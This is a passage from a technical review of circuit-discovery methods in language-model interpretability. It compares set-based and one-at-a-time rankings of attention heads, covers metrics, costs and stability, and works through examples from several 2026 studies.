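JuntaLearner's default is well ahead of attribution patching, but it leads by at most 0.01 over signed exact patching, which is ordinary top-k selection.

### Where the advantage comes from

Comparing rows of the table separates four changes that are easy to confuse.

| Change | Removal effect | Faithfulness | Specificity |
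|---|---|---|---|
| Exact instead of attribution patching (both signed) | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| Signed instead of absolute ranking (exact patching) | +0.08 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| JuntaLearner's default instead of signed exact patching | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Tuning JuntaLearner | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.06 |

A researcher who now ranks heads by the absolute value of their attribution scores could get nearly all of the improvement by ranking them by signed score instead, without scoring any sets. Signed rankings do well here partly because all three measures reward helpful heads.

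The gain from tuning is hard to interpret. For each model, task and measure, the researchers took the best of 24 to 76 configurations, judged by the same scores the table reports. The highest of dozens of noisy scores will be partly due to luck, and they did no similar search for the patching baselines. Even the default settings are the ones with the best median score over each model's five tasks.

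The cleanest test of set scoring compares training on shrinking sets of heads with training on single heads throughout, using the same learner for both. A statistical model fitted to the 572 configurations estimated that shrinking sets did better on every measure in all three models. But each estimated difference was only 0.4 to 0.9 times its standard deviation, so the evidence is suggestive, not strong.

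Using witnesses worked less well. None of the three default configurations pins any, so the default results don't use the idea that resolves the rock-throwing puzzle. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three estimated scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen, it improved specificity but lowered the other two scores.

Some results suggest that scoring whole sets helps more in larger models. On Llama, JuntaLearner's default beat all the attribution baselines on every measure when the tasks were pooled. On GPT-2 small, it was within a few hundredths of both signed patching methods on almost every task, which is surprising because GPT-2 small has the best-documented backup heads. In a separate test on MIB, JuntaLearner beat exact patching on all three measures without tuning, though with only one training run per combination.

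### The choice of metric can reverse the result

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two circuit rankings for subject–verb agreement in Qwen. The first recovers the behaviour with very few heads, while the second recovers nothing until the circuit contains about 1% of the heads, then overshoots the full model. The second ranking scores higher on CPR (1.01 to 0.94), but the first scores higher on the researchers' own metric (0.76 to 0.59), which emphasises small circuits.

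The same thing happens in comparisons of whole methods. On MIB, Matryoshka attribution has a higher CPR than JuntaLearner, mostly because Matryoshka attribution's circuits outperform the model. On a measure that penalises departures from the model's performance in either direction, JuntaLearner scores 9.1 out of 12 and Matryoshka attribution scores 1.0. But Matryoshka attribution is still ahead on faithfulness when small circuits count for more, so outperforming the model doesn't explain its whole advantage.

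Each method does best at what its training rewards. Matryoshka attribution is trained to preserve the behaviour when everything outside the set is patched, while JuntaLearner is trained to destroy the behaviour by patching the set itself. In the 15 comparisons, Matryoshka attribution scored better than JuntaLearner's default on faithfulness in eight, while the default scored better on removal effect in 12 and on specificity in 13.

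These aims can require different sets even in a single layer. In the redundancy example, the best pair to keep is a₃ and one copy of u, but the most damaging pair to remove is the two copies of u, so no single ranking can place both pairs in its top two positions.

A large removal effect can also come from heads that aren't specific to the task. On Qwen, a signed version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients matched the strongest methods on removal effect in four of five tasks. But its specificity was negative in three, meaning that removing its circuits damaged other tasks more than the intended one. Its top heads also recurred across tasks, so it was probably finding heads that the model needs for almost everything.

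### What the methods cost

Exact patching takes longer as the number of components grows, whereas JuntaLearner's running time depends on the number of training steps, sets and prompts, regardless of the number of heads. On Llama, which has 1,024 heads, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than exact patching. These times don't include the search for good settings.

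Matryoshka attribution needs even fewer passes. For whole heads and MLP blocks, it used 500 backward passes per MIB task, while exact patching used 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes. Masks over edges need far more memory. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 GPUs to find circuits in CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges. One of the circuits had only 1,041 edges and answered 79% of logic questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model.

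In a large model, the strongest argument for set-based methods may be speed. They can match exact patching in a fraction of the time, even when they don't find better circuits.

### Nested circuits

JuntaLearner and Matryoshka attribution both test sets during training but end with a ranked list, so the circuit of size 10 must contain the circuit of size 5. The best sets need not be nested, as the cancellation example showed. Ranking a₃ first and a₁ second gives a fidelity of 0.2 for one component and 0.28 for two, while ranking a₁ first and a₂ second gives 0.08 and 0.8. The better list depends on how much the researcher cares about fidelity at each size.

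Arora and colleagues checked whether circuits in real models are nested when nothing forces them to be. They trained separate masks at six to nine sparsity levels for each MIB task and measured how much of each smaller circuit reappeared in the larger ones. On average, 97% reappeared with one mask method and 90% with the other. For Llama on multiple-choice questions, the second method's overlap was only 80%.

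This suggests that a ranked list usually loses little, at least for whole heads and MLP blocks. But the masks are only the sets that gradient descent found, and similar training runs may converge on the same components even when a different set would do better. Overlap is also more likely when the larger circuit includes much of the model. A circuit with half of the components would contain about half of any smaller circuit by chance.

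## How can one tell whether a ranking can be trusted?

A researcher who has ranked components one at a time can test the ranking without using a method that scores sets. The table lists six checks and how many runs each would take if the researcher had ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads alone and selected ten. One run is a pass over all the test prompts.

| Check | Extra cost | What it can't show |
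|---|---|---|
| Size of Q's off-diagonal entries | 1 run, with nothing ablated | Interactions that arise in later layers |
| Joint effect against the sum of separate effects | 1 run | Interactions that cancel out; backups outside the set |
| Noising against denoising | 144 runs | Which set of ten is best |
| All subsets of the selected heads | 1,013 runs | Anything about the rejected heads |
| Swapping one selected head for one rejected head | 1,340 runs | Improvements that need two swaps at once |
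| Comparison with 1,000 random sets of ten | 1,000 runs | Whether a better-chosen set exists |

### Checks within a single layer

Within one attention block or feed-forward layer, Q makes most of the other checks unnecessary. Since many small entries can add up, the typical size of an off-diagonal entry says little. A more useful number is

(sum of all entries of Q among the removed components) / (sum of their diagonal entries)

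This ratio is the joint damage divided by the sum of the separate damages, without compensation. It is 4/2 = 2 for the two copies of u in the redundancy example and 1/19, or about 0.05, for the cancelling pair. A researcher can also use Q to calculate the effect of any swap.

To check a ranking of components in different layers, the researcher has to run the model. A natural first step is to compare the rankings produced by noising and denoising. A low correlation between them is a warning, but a high correlation is weaker evidence that the rankings can be trusted, as the IOI results showed.

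### A five-head set, worked through

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested claims about what attention heads do in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were short questions about arithmetic, digits, dates, times and comparisons. Quirke zeroed each head, measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell, and ranked the heads by the fall on one task minus the largest fall on any other. Quirke then ablated all 31 non-empty subsets of the top five heads.

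In Llama-3-8B, ablating each of the five heads selected for digit questions (such as whether a number is odd or prime) separately caused damage of 0.177, 0.137, 0.119, 0.103 and 0.095. These add up to 0.631, but ablating all five together caused damage of 0.545. The difference, −0.086, is the sum of 26 interactions: 10 between pairs, 10 among groups of three, 5 among groups of four and 1 among all five.

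Duplicates would make the joint damage larger than the sum of the individual damages, so redundancy does not dominate within this set. But −0.086 could be the total of several small interactions or of large ones with opposite signs. Testing the intermediate subsets can distinguish these cases. For example, if two heads caused damage of 0.177 and 0.137 separately and 0.314 together, they would not interact.

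The same comparison gives similar results for two tasks in all three models.

| Model | Task | Sum of separate damage | Joint damage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Arithmetic | 0.385 | 0.364 | 0.95 |
| Llama | Arithmetic | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.90 |
| Mistral | Arithmetic | 1.062 | 0.951 | 0.90 |
| Qwen | Digits | 0.286 | 0.242 | 0.85 |
| Llama | Digits | 0.631 | 0.545 | 0.86 |
| Mistral | Digits | 0.718 | 0.543 | 0.76 |

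Quirke concludes from the subset tests that some sets, such as Qwen's arithmetic set, depend mainly on one head, while others, such as Llama's digit set, spread the effect over all five. In Qwen's set, head 23.12 alone does damage of 0.258. Testing the subsets took 45 to 90 minutes per model and task on one A100 GPU. The number of tests doubles with every extra head, so the 26-head IOI circuit would need 67 million.

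Quirke also ablated random groups of 32 heads and estimated each head's effect from the results. This recovered Qwen's main arithmetic head and Llama's top digit head, but not every member of the five-head sets. The top of a ranking may therefore be more reliable than the positions near the cut-off.

A nearly additive set of heads can still be a poor answer. In Mistral's arithmetic set, ablating head 0.29 causes most of the damage, but it also harms another task almost as much. None of these checks shows what a head computes. When Quirke ablated Llama's head 0.5 and then restored its output on the same prompt, the damage to digit questions disappeared, but moving that output into a prompt with a different digit question had almost no effect on the answer.

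### Interactions between pairs of edges

Edges need a cheaper test, because GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, analyse the interaction between two edges that feed the same input of a later component. If patching changes that input by d₁ and d₂, then for small changes

interaction ≈ d₁ᵀHd₂

where H is the Hessian of the metric with respect to that input in the clean run.

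The derivation varies the strength of each patch separately from 0 to 1. The interaction is exactly the average of d₁ᵀHd₂ over all combinations of strengths, with H recalculated at each one. Using only the clean value of H introduces an error that shrinks with the cube of the changes' size. The formula has the same form as the one for INT, but it describes the interaction between two chosen edges rather than between one component and everything else.

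The approximation could be a useful screening test. Multiplying H by d₁ takes about as much computation as a few gradient calculations, and the result gives that edge's interaction with every other edge into the same input. But the formula can fail for large changes and at the kinks of functions such as ReLU. It also doesn't cover edges that follow one another, where patching the later edge can overwrite the effect of patching the earlier one.

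The paper's experiments test the idea only indirectly. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network to predict which edges belong to a circuit, using small transformers with known circuits. On 16 unseen cases, the median AUC was 0.946, and it fell to 0.926 when the network couldn't pass information between edges. For circuits no larger than the true ones, median precision fell more, from 0.534 to 0.381. Information about neighbouring edges seems to help, though the researchers note that interactions may not be the only reason. ACDC and ordinary attribution patching both had higher precision than the full network.

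### Swaps and random sets

One can test the cut-off directly by replacing a selected component with a rejected one. If the swap improves the circuit, the top-k set isn't the best of its size. Testing only components near the cut-off takes less compute, but it can miss a duplicate at the top of the list. Even trying every one-for-one swap can miss a cancelling pair if both members are outside the top-k set, as in the four-component version of the cancellation example.

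Comparing a circuit with random sets is a weaker test, and it can mislead if the sizes differ. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of published analysis settings, 7,561 of which produced a circuit. Mahale summarized each circuit in a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. The statements for two circuits differed 73% of the time, compared with 68% for random circuits with the same mix of sizes.

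When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered ones disagreed 27% of the time and the random ones 42%. The discovered circuits had seemed less consistent than random ones because a random circuit of 1,000 edges or more touches every head and MLP block, so it always produces the same statement.

Even at equal size, a set can beat random sets just because it contains components that every task needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks, measuring overlap as the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit. With one attribution method, any two tasks' circuits in the Gemma-2 models had an overlap of at least 0.62, and the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical. A stricter check is to ablate another task's circuit and see whether that does as much damage.

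### When several circuits are equally good

Redundancy can mean that a ranking has no single right answer. In the redundancy example, a₃ makes an equally good pair with either copy of u. If a layer had ten equally strong signals with two copies of each, there would be 1,024 equally good sets of ten.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They trained a mask to find one circuit, then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both chose the right name every time. The two shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either circuit. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

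Repeating the search 20 times gave circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6% and only 11 edges in common. A circuit with just those 11 edges was more than 90% accurate, and one with just three of them reached 86.7%. The three edges form a path from the input through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output.

Chen and colleagues also removed these three edges from the full model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. The small effect of removing one edge is surprising because the three lie on a single path, and cutting any of them should break that path. A leave-one-out ranking by accuracy would put all three near the bottom. The margin can also shrink without changing accuracy until the answer changes.

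These circuits had to work under zero ablation, which prevents the rest of the model from supplying useful information but also puts the model in a state it never normally enters. Head 10.7 is an odd choice for a three-edge circuit because it is a negative name mover, which lowers the right name's score in the intact model. It may help here because, without its usual inputs, it attends about equally to every word. The repeated name then counts twice, so the head lowers that name's score more than the right name's. If so, the circuit solves the task in a way the intact model may not use.

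The choice of ablation also affects how different the circuits look. With zero ablation, changing the order in which ACDC tested heads produced circuits that averaged 2,195 edges, and 4% of the edges found in any circuit appeared in all of them. With values from corrupted prompts, the circuits averaged 353 edges and shared 29%. The training target had a similar effect on Edge Pruning. Circuits trained only to give the right answer shared 5% of their edges, while those trained to match all the model's predictions shared 29%. The circuits still differ in every case, but the 4.1% figure depends partly on a permissive test.

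Alternative circuits can also exist without redundancy. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small models questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their values from a simpler question, here one whose answer is Simba. Patching all 12 usually changed the model's preferred answer to the simpler question's answer.

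Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. Yet only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted by more than the threshold. The neurons' effects may simply add up. If the right answer leads by 2.5 and each of the 12 neurons reduces that lead by 1, any three are enough to change the answer. Consistent with this, such non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less confident, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for confidence after seeing some of the results.

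### Circuits that change with the data

A circuit can also change when the researcher uses a different sample of prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same task and compared the resulting circuits. The circuits found with their new scoring method overlapped at least as much as those found with integrated gradients, and were similarly faithful. Some of the earlier instability therefore came from how researchers estimated the scores.

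Integrated gradients multiplies an activation's total change by its average gradient, whereas the new method multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change at that step. Suppose an activation rises by 1 in one step while its gradient is 4, then stays constant in the next step while its gradient is 0. Integrated gradients gives it a score of 2, but the new method gives the correct score of 4.

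Rephrasing the prompts sometimes produced a very different circuit. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from one group shared almost no edges with circuits from the other. Adding more prompts from the same templates won't remove this difference. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways.

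Low overlap alone, however, doesn't show that the model computes the answer differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found different circuits for copying rare and common words, but the edges specific to one group of words also helped with the others. To check that this test could detect a real difference, the researchers applied it to small transformers trained to use two separate rules, and it detected the difference. Wu and colleagues give an example of failed transfer, where patching a circuit meant to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular ones on another prompt.

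Circuits can also have similar accuracy but behave differently. Mahale found that pairs of IOI circuits agreed on which prompts they got right barely more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). Comparing answers prompt by prompt can therefore help distinguish interchangeable circuits from those that merely have similar scores.

A bad faithfulness score on a single prompt is weaker evidence, because faithfulness divides by the full model's change between the corrupted and clean prompts. When that change is close to zero, even a small mismatch gives a huge ratio. On one prompt, Wu and colleagues saw the error rise from 0.267 with 31 edges to around 80 with a larger circuit.

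### Unstable, or stable but wrong?

To check whether a ranking is stable, a researcher can resample the prompts, rank the components again and compare the top k. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap (Jaccard index) above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. For sets of ten, that means about nine components in common. The circuits in their study averaged 0.561.

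The next step is to add prompts. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that an edge's exact effect typically varied across prompts by about half its average size, and attribution patching estimates often varied by more than their average. If the variation equals the average, a score averaged over 100 prompts still has an error of about 10%, so two edges whose scores differ by 5% will often swap ranks. Four times as many prompts would halve the error. If the overlap rises with more prompts, sampling noise was at least part of the problem. If it stays low, the researcher should analyse each template separately and test whether the competing circuits can replace one another.

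Méloux and colleagues stress that instability doesn't prove several circuits are equally good. A researcher can also make a circuit more stable without making it more accurate. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search on many reduced versions of the data and leaves out components that the search doesn't select often enough. This avoids arbitrary choices near the cut-off, but a duplicate that always scores highly stays in the circuit.

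More data can't correct a ranking that is stable but wrong. In the redundancy example, a keep-one ranking puts the two copies of u first even when Q is known exactly. Only a test that changes the set, such as a swap, reveals the mistake.

A ranking can pass the set-based tests and still mislead. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Zeroing them reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their joint effect, no pair interacted beyond the threshold, and the same neuron ranked first on all ten questions and on ten new ones. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital questions, the lead hardly changed. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model depended on, and there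 was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.
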